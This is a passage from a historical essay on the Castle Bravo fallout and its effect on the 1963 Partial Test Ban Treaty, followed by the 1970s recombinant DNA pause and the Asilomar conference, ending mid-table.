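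At the midnight briefing before the test, they expected light and variable winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet. To be cautious, they assumed the wind at 10,000 feet would blow eastward at 10 knots, which gave an overall drift towards Rongelap and Rongerik. They calculated that fallout would take 12 to 15 hours to reach Rongelap, and concluded that none should arrive. General Percy Clarkson, who commanded the task force, and Alvin Graves, its scientific director, let the test go ahead. Bravo exploded at 6.45 a.m. on 1 March.

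Ten minutes later, the top of the cloud was 75 miles wide, and it grew to about 100. The cloud carried coral grains that fell quickly because they were much bigger than the fine dust that stays aloft. The winds would carry debris from directly above the reef along a line that passed about 45 miles from Rongelap. Dust from a column with a radius of 7.5 miles would probably have missed the atoll, but a cloud with a radius of 50 miles covered it.

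The evidence points to a badly misjudged risk more than to a deliberate exposure, though some writers believe that commanders knowingly let the fallout blow over the islanders. In *Remembering Castle Bravo*, published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a campaign group, Hughes says that recently declassified documents cast doubt on the claim that it was an accident. The record of the midnight briefing shows that commanders knew the fallout might drift towards Rongelap but expected it to arrive too late to matter. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that low-level winds did not carry the dust to Rongelap. Their defence of the task force needs some caution, because Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the defence agency, but photographs of the cloud support their argument about the winds.

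The forecasters had some warning before Bravo. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported that some fallout might have come from the cloud's stratospheric top. The task force considered the question academic. After Bravo an Air Force officer, Norair Lulejian, claimed that scaling up the results of a small Nevada explosion would have shown the danger. Navy scientists had done this months earlier, and their map put the inhabited atolls outside the dangerous area. Plank's report was the better warning, but nobody had the measurements to settle whether he was right.

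Bravo's unexpectedly high yield made the fallout worse, but Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a bomb of the planned size would also have contaminated Rongelap. Later Castle tests partly support them. Union, a 6.9-megaton bomb on a barge in the lagoon, gave Rongelap about 3.4 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure). Koon, which exploded on land with less than a sixtieth of Union's yield, gave it about 6. The winds differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but exploding a bomb on coral clearly increased the fallout a great deal. Bravo gave Rongelap about 180 roentgens, counting the dose people would have received if they had stayed.

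### Two days on Rongelap

Powder began falling on Rongelap late in the morning, whitening the trees and sticking to people's skin and hair. Nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout, but they knew tests were coming, had felt the explosion, and guessed what the powder was. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells and told people not to drink the water.

On Rongerik, 28 American servicemen ran a weather station with an automatic radiation detector. By 2.50 that afternoon, its reading had gone off the scale. The men had no training in using the instrument, but they reported the reading by radio. Commanders doubted it because a survey plane had found no contamination. They believed the plane had been near Rongerik, but it had changed its route and never went there.

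Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that by nine that evening the commanders had enough information to deduce that both atolls needed evacuating. The commanders instead asked for two survey flights, and mistakes in the command ship's radio room delayed the messages by about 12 hours. Shortly after midnight, the servicemen received an order to stop work and stay inside metal buildings. The people of Rongelap got no such warning until a survey party landed the following evening.

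On the morning of 2 March, Captain Louis Chrestensen, a radiation monitor, flew to Rongerik, found dangerous levels and began evacuating the servicemen on his own initiative. That evening the party on Rongelap measured 1.4 roentgens an hour. At that rate, a person would exceed the task force's limit for the whole operation, 3.9 roentgens, in under three hours. A destroyer had to sail from Bikini, and the islanders left the next morning, about two days after the explosion.

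The estimates made at the time covered only radiation from outside the body:

| Place | People | Estimated dose (roentgens) | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongerik (servicemen) | 28 | 78 | 2 March |
| Rongelap Island | 64 | 130 | 3 March |
| Ailinginae (a fishing party) | 18 | 80 | 3 March |
| Utirik | 154 | 17 | 4 March |
| Ailuk | about 400 | 13 | No |

The radiation from fallout drops about tenfold each time its age increases sevenfold, so people receive much of their dose early. By this rule, evacuating Rongelap 24 hours after the explosion instead of about 52 would have spared people roughly a third of the dose they received there. Moving them before the test, as the Navy did in 1946, would have spared them the entire dose.

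The decision not to evacuate Ailuk is the hardest to defend. Commanders expected its people to receive nearly 20 roentgens, about five times the limit for their own staff, and two ships were available for an evacuation. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that evacuating on 4 March would have cut the dose by two thirds. But moving people through the surf was dangerous, as the evacuation of Utirik had shown, and there was no agreed standard for when to evacuate.

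### The *Lucky Dragon*

The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, was fishing about 85 miles east of the explosion. Aircraft had searched the area for ships beforehand and missed it. White flakes fell on the deck, and by evening the men were being sick. *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* (Torres, 2023) quotes one of the men comparing the flakes to sleet.

The boat reached its home port of Yaizu on 14 March, and within two days the story was in the international press. According to the National Security Archive, later research put the crew's exposure at about 290 roentgens. Japanese doctors wanted to know what was in the ash, but American specialists withheld its composition for security reasons. In May an AEC medical report warned it was "unwise to assume at this point that all will recover". Congress's atomic energy committee also received the report, with a request to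 keep it quiet.

Aikichi Kuboyama, the radio operator, died in September. Torres calls him the first direct casualty of thermonuclear weapons, while the Archive says only that radiation may have aggravated his liver disease. The United States gave his widow a million yen, about $2,800, and in January 1955 paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests.

### The health of the islanders

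Many of the people from Rongelap had nausea or burning skin when they reached Kwajalein. Over the following weeks they lost hair, developed burns where the dust had touched them, and had low white blood cell counts. They recovered from these early effects, but thyroid disease appeared about a decade later, and most of the Rongelap children who were under ten in 1954 eventually developed it. Fallout contains radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid when people swallow it.

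Later cancers are harder to attribute to fallout. The Nuclear Museum quotes a 2010 estimate by experts at the National Cancer Institute that fallout from all the tests might account for up to 1.6% of cancers, about 170 cases, among Marshall Islanders alive between 1948 and 1970. That implies around 10,600 cancers in total. Chance alone could easily change that total by 100 or more in either direction, so counting cases across the country could hardly confirm the estimate. The harm would be easier to see on the northern atolls, where doses were highest, but few people lived there.

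Doctors advised in 1954 that the people of Rongelap should receive no more radiation for at least 12 years. The government took them home three years later, when the island's radiation was still about eight times the normal level. American scientists then wrote that the islanders' life there would provide valuable data. The Nuclear Museum reports that doctors rarely brought a translator to explain their tests and pills. Many islanders came to believe that the Americans were using them as guinea pigs, and in 1985 they left Rongelap again.

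### What officials said in March 1954

On 11 March the AEC announced that a "routine" test had unexpectedly exposed 28 Americans and 236 islanders to some radioactivity. It said they had moved to Kwajalein according to plan, had no burns, and were all well. Visible burns take two to four weeks to develop, so they had probably not yet appeared. But 18 of the 64 people from Rongelap Island had arrived with itching or burning skin and eyes, or had lost their appetite and felt sick. The plan was to send patrol ships that were hours away, because the Navy's Pacific command had declined to set aside ships or aircraft for an evacuation.

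Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, held a press conference with President Eisenhower on 31 March. He admitted that the yield had been about double the estimate, but blamed the fallout on an unexpected change in the wind. Strauss may have believed this. The AEC's scientific advisers heard that same day that the heavy fallout lay in a strip only 20 miles wide, which a change in the wind could have explained. But less than two weeks later, Clarkson and Graves wrote that the forecast had been essentially correct, with an error of about 10 degrees in the important upper winds. Air Force weather officers objected to taking the blame, but the wind explanation lasted for decades.

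His claim that the *Lucky Dragon* must have been well inside the official danger area was also wrong. The Archive puts the boat 14 miles outside it, and Kunkle and Ristvet about 25. The area's boundary had little to do with radiation, so the crew could have learned little about fallout from it. The task force had drawn it to keep foreign observers from learning the bombs' yields. After the boat came home, the military made the area ten times larger.

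In December Strauss told the secretary of state that the people of Rongelap and Utirik had been evacuated "immediately", though those on Rongelap had waited two days and those on Utirik three.

At the press conference, a reporter asked how powerful a hydrogen bomb could be. Strauss replied that one could be made large enough to "take out a city", any city. His answer alarmed the public more than his reassurances calmed it. Torres argues that the fear of human extinction dates from Bravo, because writers had hardly mentioned the possibility before 1954 and discussed it constantly afterwards. Physicists had already considered the end of all life, in secret, in 1942, and in 1950 Szilard said on American radio that a hydrogen bomb could be designed to kill everyone with radioactive dust. But nobody had built the weapon he described, whereas newspapers in 1954 could report on 23 sick fishermen.

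Bravo was therefore both a public signal and strong new evidence, so it is hard to tell which moved people to join the campaign against testing. An American civil defence booklet from 1955, quoted by Torres, suggests that the evidence mattered. According to the booklet, people living a few miles from a target could once assume they were safe, but the 1954 tests had shown that winds could carry deadly fallout nearly 200 miles.

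## From fallout to the test ban, 1954–1963

On 5 August 1963 the foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned their nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In the nine years since Bravo, protest had spread from Japan, geneticists and the AEC had argued over whether small doses of radiation did any harm, and negotiations had stalled over how to detect secret tests.

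### Japan and India

Laypeople, not scientists, organised the first mass protest. In *The Early Days of the Campaign Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs*, Nishimoto (1995) credits Tokyo housewives and fishmongers with starting a petition against hydrogen bombs. The fishmongers had a direct interest because customers were afraid of radioactive tuna. The organisers avoided party politics, and signing required almost nothing of people. According to *The Power of Protest*, 32 million people eventually signed, about a third of Japan's population.

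On 2 April 1954, a month after Bravo, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on test explosions, even if limits on making and storing bombs had to wait. He also wanted the nuclear powers to publish what they knew about the weapons' effects and admit what they did not, because he thought informed public opinion would put the most effective pressure on them. On 19 April the UN Disarmament Commission voted down a Soviet proposal to add India, China and Czechoslovakia to its negotiating group. In July it attached Nehru's statement to its *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954) without endorsing it.

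Nehru had separated testing from disarmament, which made an agreement much easier to verify. Checking a limit on stockpiles means sending inspectors into arsenals, but a hydrogen bomb test can be detected from far away. In February 1955 the British MP John Strachey told the House of Commons that a halt to tests would be "self-policing", a phrase he credited to Oppenheimer. The prime minister declined to support a halt (Hansard, 1955). Strachey was right about large explosions in the open air, but small underground explosions turned out to be much harder to detect.

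### The Russell–Einstein manifesto and Pugwash

The philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of human extinction in a BBC broadcast on 23 December 1954, to an audience that Torres puts at six or seven million. Encouraged by the letters he received, Russell asked Einstein to join him in a public statement. Einstein agreed in one of his last letters, which reached Russell after the news of Einstein's death.

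Eleven people signed the statement, nine of whom had already won Nobel Prizes. The signatories included Joliot-Curie, who had refused to keep fission secret in 1939, and Rotblat, who had walked out of Los Alamos. The text was more careful than Russell's broadcast, in which he had told listeners that a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely" to end the human race. Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) said that it "might quite possibly" do so. The signatories also cut his figure for the largest possible bomb from 25,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb to 2,500.

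The Russell–Einstein Manifesto asked governments to give up war, not just to ban tests. It argued that any promise not to use hydrogen bombs would collapse once fighting began. It also invited scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and assess the danger, and reported that the experts who knew most were the gloomiest. This could have helped a worried scientist who felt alone, though nobody had surveyed the experts to check the claim.

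The meeting took two years to arrange. In July 1957 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, gathered in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. One of their committees suggested that promptly suspending tests could be a good first step towards controlling nuclear weapons. Szilard attended but would not sign the statement, because he thought it argued for a halt to testing in a "somewhat misleading, even though very meek, fashion". He still considered the meeting an important experiment. Soviet and American scientists continued to meet under the Pugwash name.

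### The dispute over low doses

A hydrogen bomb throws some of its debris into the stratosphere, and this debris settles over much of the world for years. Scientists worried most about strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission, half of which decays in 29 years. It falls on pasture, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. Their growing bones take up strontium-90 because it is chemically similar to calcium. Its radiation then reaches the bone and the marrow, where blood cells form, and can cause bone cancer and leukaemia.

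Everyone agreed that large doses of radiation caused cancer. Fallout gave most people perhaps a tenth of what they already received from natural sources, and nobody had direct evidence about doses that small. AEC scientists assumed that there was a safe dose, below which the body repairs the damage, as it does with small amounts of alcohol. Many geneticists doubted it. They had found that mutations in fruit flies rose in direct proportion to the dose, down to 25 roentgens, and if mutations could cause cancer then cancer might follow the same rule. In that case,

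expected cases = people exposed × dose per person × risk per unit of dose,

and a tiny dose to everyone on Earth does as much harm as a large dose to a small city. If there is a safe dose and fallout stays below it, the expected number is zero.

Edward Lewis, a fruit-fly geneticist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), looked for an answer in human records. He compared survivors of the atomic bombs, adults treated with X-rays for arthritis of the spine, babies treated with X-rays for an enlarged thymus, and American radiologists (Caron, 2003, *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*). The groups' doses differed enormously, but in each group he found roughly two extra cases of leukaemia a year per million people for every *rad* they had received. (A rad is a unit of absorbed dose, here about the same as a roentgen.) *Science* published his paper in May 1957.

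The next month a congressional committee asked him how many Americans would die each year of leukaemia caused by fallout. Lewis assumed an average dose of 0.001 roentgens a year. Someone exposed for 30 years would then have accumulated 0.03, and for a population of 170 million the sum is roughly

170,000,000 × 0.03 × 2/1,000,000 ≈ 10 deaths a year.

Lewis estimated that fallout would eventually cause ten extra cases of leukaemia a year in the United States. His estimate for 1957 was one to three, because the fallout was still building up. About 10,000 Americans a year were developing leukaemia anyway, so nobody could have found the extra ten in the statistics.

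The committee on radiation at Pugwash made a similar calculation for the whole world. If harm was proportional to dose, the previous six years of tests would cause about 100,000 cases of leukaemia and bone cancer over 30 years, on top of about 10 million natural ones. The Pugwash Conference (1957) warned that the true number might be several times larger or smaller. An extra 100,000 cases would be much larger than the random variation in 10 million, which is only about 3,000. But the increase would still be hard to detect, because doctors were also getting better at diagnosing these diseases and fallout had left no unexposed population for comparison.

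Lewis's critics had some good points. Austin Brues, who ran biological research at one of the AEC's laboratories, noted that some bomb survivors whom Lewis counted as lightly exposed had suffered acute radiation sickness, so their doses must have been higher than he thought. That left him with even less evidence about low doses. A. W. Kimball, a statistician at another AEC laboratory, found that Lewis had mislabelled his margins of error. He argued that the data could not settle the shape of the curve or establish a safe dose.

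Lewis had told the committee much the same. He had only one small set of data below 100 roentgens, and he called a straight line the prudent assumption, though he had not proved it. Ernest Pollard, a biophysicist at Yale, gave the best reason for it at the hearings. He argued that officials would lose little by wrongly assuming that every dose did harm, but people would die if they wrongly assumed that a safe dose existed. Shields Warren, the AEC's former chief of biology and medicine, thought policy should follow the most likely case, which he believed was that a safe dose existed. Fermi and Szilard had had a similar disagreement in 1939 about what it meant to be conservative.

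Radiation regulators now generally assume that no dose is safe, but scientists still debate this assumption. A 2023 paper, *Muller misled the Pugwash Conference on radiation risks*, accuses Hermann Muller, the geneticist who discovered that X-rays cause mutations, of giving the delegates a biased account of the evidence.

### Pauling against Teller

Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Caltech, used Lewis's rate to estimate deaths. In April 1957 he told a reporter that Britain's coming hydrogen bomb tests could cause 1,000 fatal cases of leukaemia, according to *Radiation Hazards*, a newspaper report of the time. In May he launched a petition for an international agreement to stop testing. About 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks, and by the time he took it to the United Nations it had 11,021 signatures from 49 countries. A third of the signers were biologists. Caron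 reports that many physicists declined, some because they had no personal knowledge of the danger, and that most leading American scientists did not sign.

Pauling's critics accused him of exaggerating, but his totals were not extreme. In November 1958 he estimated that each year of testing would kill about 15,000 people then living, as Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009) records. The Pugwash figure of 100,000 cases from six years of tests is about 17,000 a year. Lewis himself thought Pauling should not have multiplied the risk by the whole world's population, because most fallout stayed in the northern hemisphere. The scientists at Pugwash called the hazard small compared with natural ones, while Pauling said governments were sacrificing lives.

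Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, also called the risk small. He pointed out that people in Denver, a mile above sea level, received about twice the normal dose of cosmic rays without any obvious increase in leukaemia. This was weak evidence, because by Lewis's estimate the extra cosmic rays would raise Denver's leukaemia rate by only about 3%, which nobody would notice without a careful study.

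Libby argued mainly that the free world needed the tests to survive. Teller took the same view when he debated Pauling on television in San Francisco in February 1958. According to KQED's *The Great Opposites; Fallout and Disarmament* (1958), he said there was no conclusive evidence that small doses of radiation did harm, and that only military strength, including testing, would deter the Soviet Union. He and the physicist Albert Latter wrote elsewhere that a luminous wristwatch could give its wearer far more radiation than fallout did, and that small doses might even be beneficial.

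George Beadle, who ran biology at Caltech, observed that people who believed in deterrence tended to dismiss the hazard, while people who feared an arms race made scientific-sounding arguments against testing. Better data would therefore have changed few minds. A harder question was whether three governments could impose even a small risk on people in every other country, who had not agreed to it and might gain nothing from it. The Pugwash committee thought the usual justifications for a hazard could not apply here.

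Fear of speaking out was probably not the main obstacle for geneticists. Alfred Sturtevant, also at Caltech, publicly contradicted the AEC in June 1954, although he thought the tests might be worth the risk. In 1955 the AEC kept Muller from speaking at an international conference on atomic energy, on the grounds that his paper mentioned Hiroshima. He sat in the audience during the genetics session, and the other delegates gave him a standing ovation.

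### Baby teeth in St. Louis

Lewis had complained that the AEC published too little about how much fallout people were absorbing. In December 1958 a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis, Missouri, began measuring it themselves. The biologist Barry Commoner helped found the group, and a doctor, Louise Reiss, ran the survey. The group asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, with a form giving the date and place of birth and whether the baby had been breast-fed or bottle-fed. By 1970 it had collected about 320,000 teeth.

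Baby teeth are useful because most of their mineral forms before birth and in the first year or so, then hardly changes. A tooth that fell out in 1960 therefore reflects the strontium-90 in the mother's and baby's diet in about 1953. One tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure, so the laboratory ground up teeth in batches sorted by year of birth.

Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 had risen steadily in children born in the early 1950s. Later analyses found about 50 times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born around 1950. Only the early findings could have influenced the test ban. Writers sometimes credit the later result, but children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. The survey measured exposure, not illness, so it could not show whether low doses did harm, but it gave parents a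 local measurement that did not come from the AEC.

### The Geneva experts and the moratorium

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the West did too. President Eisenhower proposed that experts first work out whether anyone could detect violations. Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva that July and August. They agreed that about 170 monitoring stations on land, with some ships, could detect explosions in the air down to about 1 kiloton (a thousandth of a megaton) and identify most underground explosions above 5 kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, because a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph.

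The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year while diplomats negotiated. The three powers rushed through their remaining tests, and by early November all of them had stopped without signing an agreement.

The technical agreement soon began to break down. American underground tests that October produced weaker tremors than the experts had assumed, so their network would fail to distinguish many more explosions from earthquakes. Latter then calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavern might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a 1-kiloton one. The cavern would have had to be enormous, but the calculation gave opponents of a ban a strong argument. American negotiators asked for more inspections, which Soviet negotiators regarded as spying.

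France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and a summit meeting on the test ban and other matters collapsed. On 1 September 1961, soon after the Berlin Wall went up, the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere. It must have been preparing for months while its diplomats negotiated. Within two weeks the Americans resumed underground tests. In late October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, about 50 megatons, and the following spring the Americans resumed atmospheric tests too.

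Negotiators had spent three years worrying about secret cheating, but the moratorium ended with open tests, so better seismographs would not have saved it. Each government could leave whenever it liked, and the one that left first, with its bombs ready to test, gained an advantage.

### The treaty

The next year was the busiest in the history of testing, with about 178 explosions. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two countries came close to war. Afterwards President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wrote that they wanted a test ban. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted at least seven, and the talks stalled again.

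The solution was to leave underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspectors. Eisenhower had already suggested a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and in August 1962, two months before the missile crisis, the United States and Britain had proposed a draft treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The Soviet Union had rejected both, but Khrushchev accepted the idea on 2 July 1963. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days.

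American military leaders supported the treaty only after Kennedy promised an energetic programme of underground tests. Teller testified against it, but the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

Tallies differ slightly in what they count as one test, but rounded figures show how little the treaty slowed testing:

| Country | Tests up to the end of 1963 | Tests from 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 350 | 680 |
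| Soviet Union | 220 | 490 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 |
| France | 9 | 200 |
| China | 0 | 45 |

The five countries together carried out more than twice as many tests after 1963 as before. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads to about 40,000 by the mid-1980s.

The treaty did much more to reduce fallout. All atmospheric tests together released about 440 megatons, more than half of it in 1961 and 1962. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980, but their tests after 1963 totaled only about 30 megatons. Strontium-90 in milk and in children's teeth fell during the rest of the decade. If harm is proportional to dose, the treaty prevented many thousands of cancers, but nobody can say how many without knowing how long the superpowers would otherwise have continued.

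### How much Bravo explains

The National Security Archive, which Pierce quotes, says Bravo helped start a movement that eventually led to the treaty. That is fair, and Bravo probably influenced what the treaty covered. The test had made people afraid of fallout, and the three governments agreed to stop producing fallout while continuing to develop weapons. Protest then faded. Governments did not agree on a ban that included underground tests until 1996, and that treaty has never come into force.

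The missile crisis explains the date of the test ban better than Bravo does, because it gave both leaders a reason to want an agreement quickly. Bravo is a poor explanation because public alarm was already strong in 1954, and governments were still testing more bombs than ever in 1962. Even after the crisis, the argument over inspections continued for months. Khrushchev also had other reasons to want an agreement. He had just completed a huge series of tests, and he was quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the ban.

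The preparation account fits the sequence fairly well. At the time of the Bravo test, the United Nations had a disarmament commission and geneticists had studied radiation and mutations for nearly 30 years, but nobody had worked out a plan for a test ban or agreed on a way to detect violations. Nehru's proposal went into an annex. By 1958 Lewis had his estimate, Pauling had his petition and the Geneva experts had designed a monitoring network. The three powers then stopped testing for almost three years, but they still had not agreed on how to detect underground tests. By the summer of 1963 they had a draft treaty that left those tests out, and they needed only ten days to agree on the text.

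The same draft had been available for almost a year, though, and the idea behind it for four years. The draft made a quick agreement possible once Khrushchev changed his mind, but it had not been enough to persuade him.

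## The pause on recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting, 1971–1975

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and as far as anyone knows, everybody complied. Seven months later about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The experiments had not made anyone ill, and the eleven admitted that the danger was only possible and had not been demonstrated.

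### Foreign genes in a gut bacterium

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts DNA from two organisms and joins the pieces, then usually copies the result. Many bacteria carry small rings of DNA called *plasmids*. If a biologist splices a foreign gene into a plasmid and puts the plasmid into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the gene each time it divides. Biologists call this *cloning* a gene. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours, and nearly all carry the gene.

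The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which grows quickly and which geneticists already knew well. But strains of *E. coli* also live in the human intestine, and they can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s. Biologists generally believed K-12 could no longer live outside the laboratory (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Microbiologists still feared that an altered K-12 might come into contact with the strains that live in people.

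Scientists worried most about two kinds of gene. The first kind came from tumour viruses such as SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look cancerous. Gut bacteria carrying SV40 genes might give people cancer. The second kind made bacteria resistant to antibiotics. These genes might spread from *E. coli* to a more dangerous bacterium and leave doctors without a treatment.

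### Pollack's telephone call

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use SV40 to carry genes into animal cells. Janet Mertz, one of his graduate students, planned a related experiment, putting SV40 genes into *E. coli* and cloning them. In June 1971 she took a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, near New York, and told the class about her plan. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), she had already considered the risks and benefits of genetic engineering and decided that the possible gains for cancer research made the project worthwhile.

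Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed. On 28 June he telephoned Berg and objected to putting the genes of a tumour virus into a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack later called the situation "pre-Hiroshima". Berg was annoyed and found the danger hard to believe, but he asked other scientists what they thought. Some felt that biologists should not manipulate genes beyond a certain point until they knew more. That autumn Berg decided to postpone putting SV40 genes into *E. coli*. He told Pollack and asked him to help organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses.

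Berg gave up an experiment after one colleague's call and some private conversations, without any public signal. It probably helped that Pollack's own research was not at stake. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a report for MIRI, quotes Pollack as saying that he would probably have explained the danger away if it had affected his own work.

About 100 scientists, nearly all of them American, attended the meeting on tumour viruses at Asilomar in January 1973. They reviewed the viruses that laboratories were studying and found no evidence that any had caused cancer in people. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, recalled that people felt less worried afterwards. Lewis had been one of the most worried. He had made viruses that combined SV40 with a common respiratory virus, and he did not want to send samples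 to other laboratories unless they promised to take precautions. In 1971 James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and now ran Cold Spring Harbor, had told him that there were ways to force him to share them.

### The two votes of June 1973

In 1972 a laboratory in San Francisco isolated EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence of six chemical letters occurs. Mertz and a Stanford colleague, Ronald Davis, found that it cuts the two strands at slightly different places, leaving a short unpaired stretch at each end. These "sticky" ends all match, so any two pieces of DNA cut with EcoRI will join, whatever organisms they came from. Berg told Grace in an interview that his own earlier method had needed many enzymes and a lot of skill, but that a high school student could soon do the same.

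In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had isolated the enzyme, spoke at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the combination into *E. coli*. Someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA. Late that afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to hold a discussion of the hazards.

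People talked about it informally that evening. The next morning, the last of the conference, the chairs gave the subject about half an hour, and those who were still there voted twice. In a 1975 account that Grace quotes, Singer gave no exact counts but wrote that the group voted "overwhelmingly" to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. A smaller but still substantial majority voted to publish the request in *Science*.

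Singer and Söll's letter was dated 17 July and appeared in *Science* that September. They wrote that biologists could now create hybrid plasmids or viruses with unpredictable behaviour. They warned that some of these might endanger laboratory workers and the public, but did not ask anyone to stop.

### The letter of July 1974

The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, and on 17 April 1974 he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By then other scientists were writing to Stanford for plasmids, and some of them planned to insert tumour virus genes, as Mertz had. Time's *DOOMSDAY* quotes Berg as saying he was "really shocked". Berg recalled that the geneticist Norton Zinder said at the meeting that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

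The committee announced its recommendations at a press conference on 18 July and published them in *Science* on 26 July. Eleven people signed. Seven had been at the MIT meeting, and the other four, Boyer, Cohen, Davis and David Hogness, were leading developers of the new methods. In Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

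- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. This type also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA that can copy itself.

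The signatories did not ask anyone to stop cloning ordinary animal genes or working on tumour viruses. They did say that scientists should weigh the cloning of animal genes carefully, because animal DNA often contains sequences found in tumour viruses. A biologist could still put frog or fruit-fly genes into *E. coli*, and the letter cited unpublished fruit-fly work by three of the signatories, Boyer, Davis and Hogness. According to Grace, the committee kept its list of experiments to halt short partly so that other scientists would accept it. The list still covered work the signatories cared about, including the experiment Berg had postponed in 1971.

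The committee also asked NIH to set up an advisory group to study the hazards and write guidelines, and it proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

### Four days at Asilomar

Berg drew up the guest list for the second Asilomar meeting, which ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 90 of the scientists were American and 60 came from twelve other countries, including the Soviet Union. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended, and a few lawyers came to speak. Critics later complained that Berg had invited too few experts in public health or the environment. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter asking that the pause continue until the public had a say, but the meeting never formally discussed it. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out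 discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people.

Three working groups had drafted recommendations in advance. Richard Novick's group, which dealt with plasmids and bacteria, wrote the longest and strictest report, and it drew the most criticism. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, feared that its recommendations would harden into legislation. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had worked on real epidemics, asked members of the group to raise their hands if they had ever handled organisms that could cause one. They sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. When Watson then called for an end to the pause, without the detailed restrictions that Novick's group wanted, Singer asked him what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter.

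Aaron Shatkin's group on animal viruses was more relaxed. Most of its members thought the work could restart under the safety rules that cancer researchers already used. Lewis alone refused to sign, and wrote a one-page minority report arguing that nobody should clone animal virus DNA until biologists had developed safer plasmids or viruses to carry it. A day later the group put out a new statement, agreed on by all eight signatories, that recommended safer carriers and hosts as well as safer laboratories. Lewis may not have been solely responsible for the change, because by then the whole meeting was discussing safer bacteria.

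Donald Brown's group, which covered the DNA of animals and plants, sorted experiments into three main levels of hazard. It gave the highest level to "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist clones random pieces of an animal's whole DNA. This dismayed researchers who would have to compete for the few laboratories with enough protection.

### Matching the precautions to the risk

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, made the strongest case for what the meeting called *biological containment*. Most earlier proposals had been for *physical containment*, which uses barriers such as filters, gloves and sealed rooms to keep organisms in. Brenner argued that biologists should also use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive if they escaped. A group of virus specialists worked late that night and had designed a safer carrier by morning.

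The two methods work well together because their effects multiply. Suppose a 10-litre culture contains 10¹³ bacteria and physical precautions let one in a million escape. That would still be 10 million bacteria. If only one in 100 million of the weakened bacteria can survive outside, the expected number of survivors is

10¹³ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.1.

These figures are invented, and in 1975 nobody knew the real ones. The calculation also assumes that escaping bacteria are no hardier than the rest.

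The final scheme is set out in Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. It had four levels of containment, plus a category of experiments that nobody should do yet:

| Level | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
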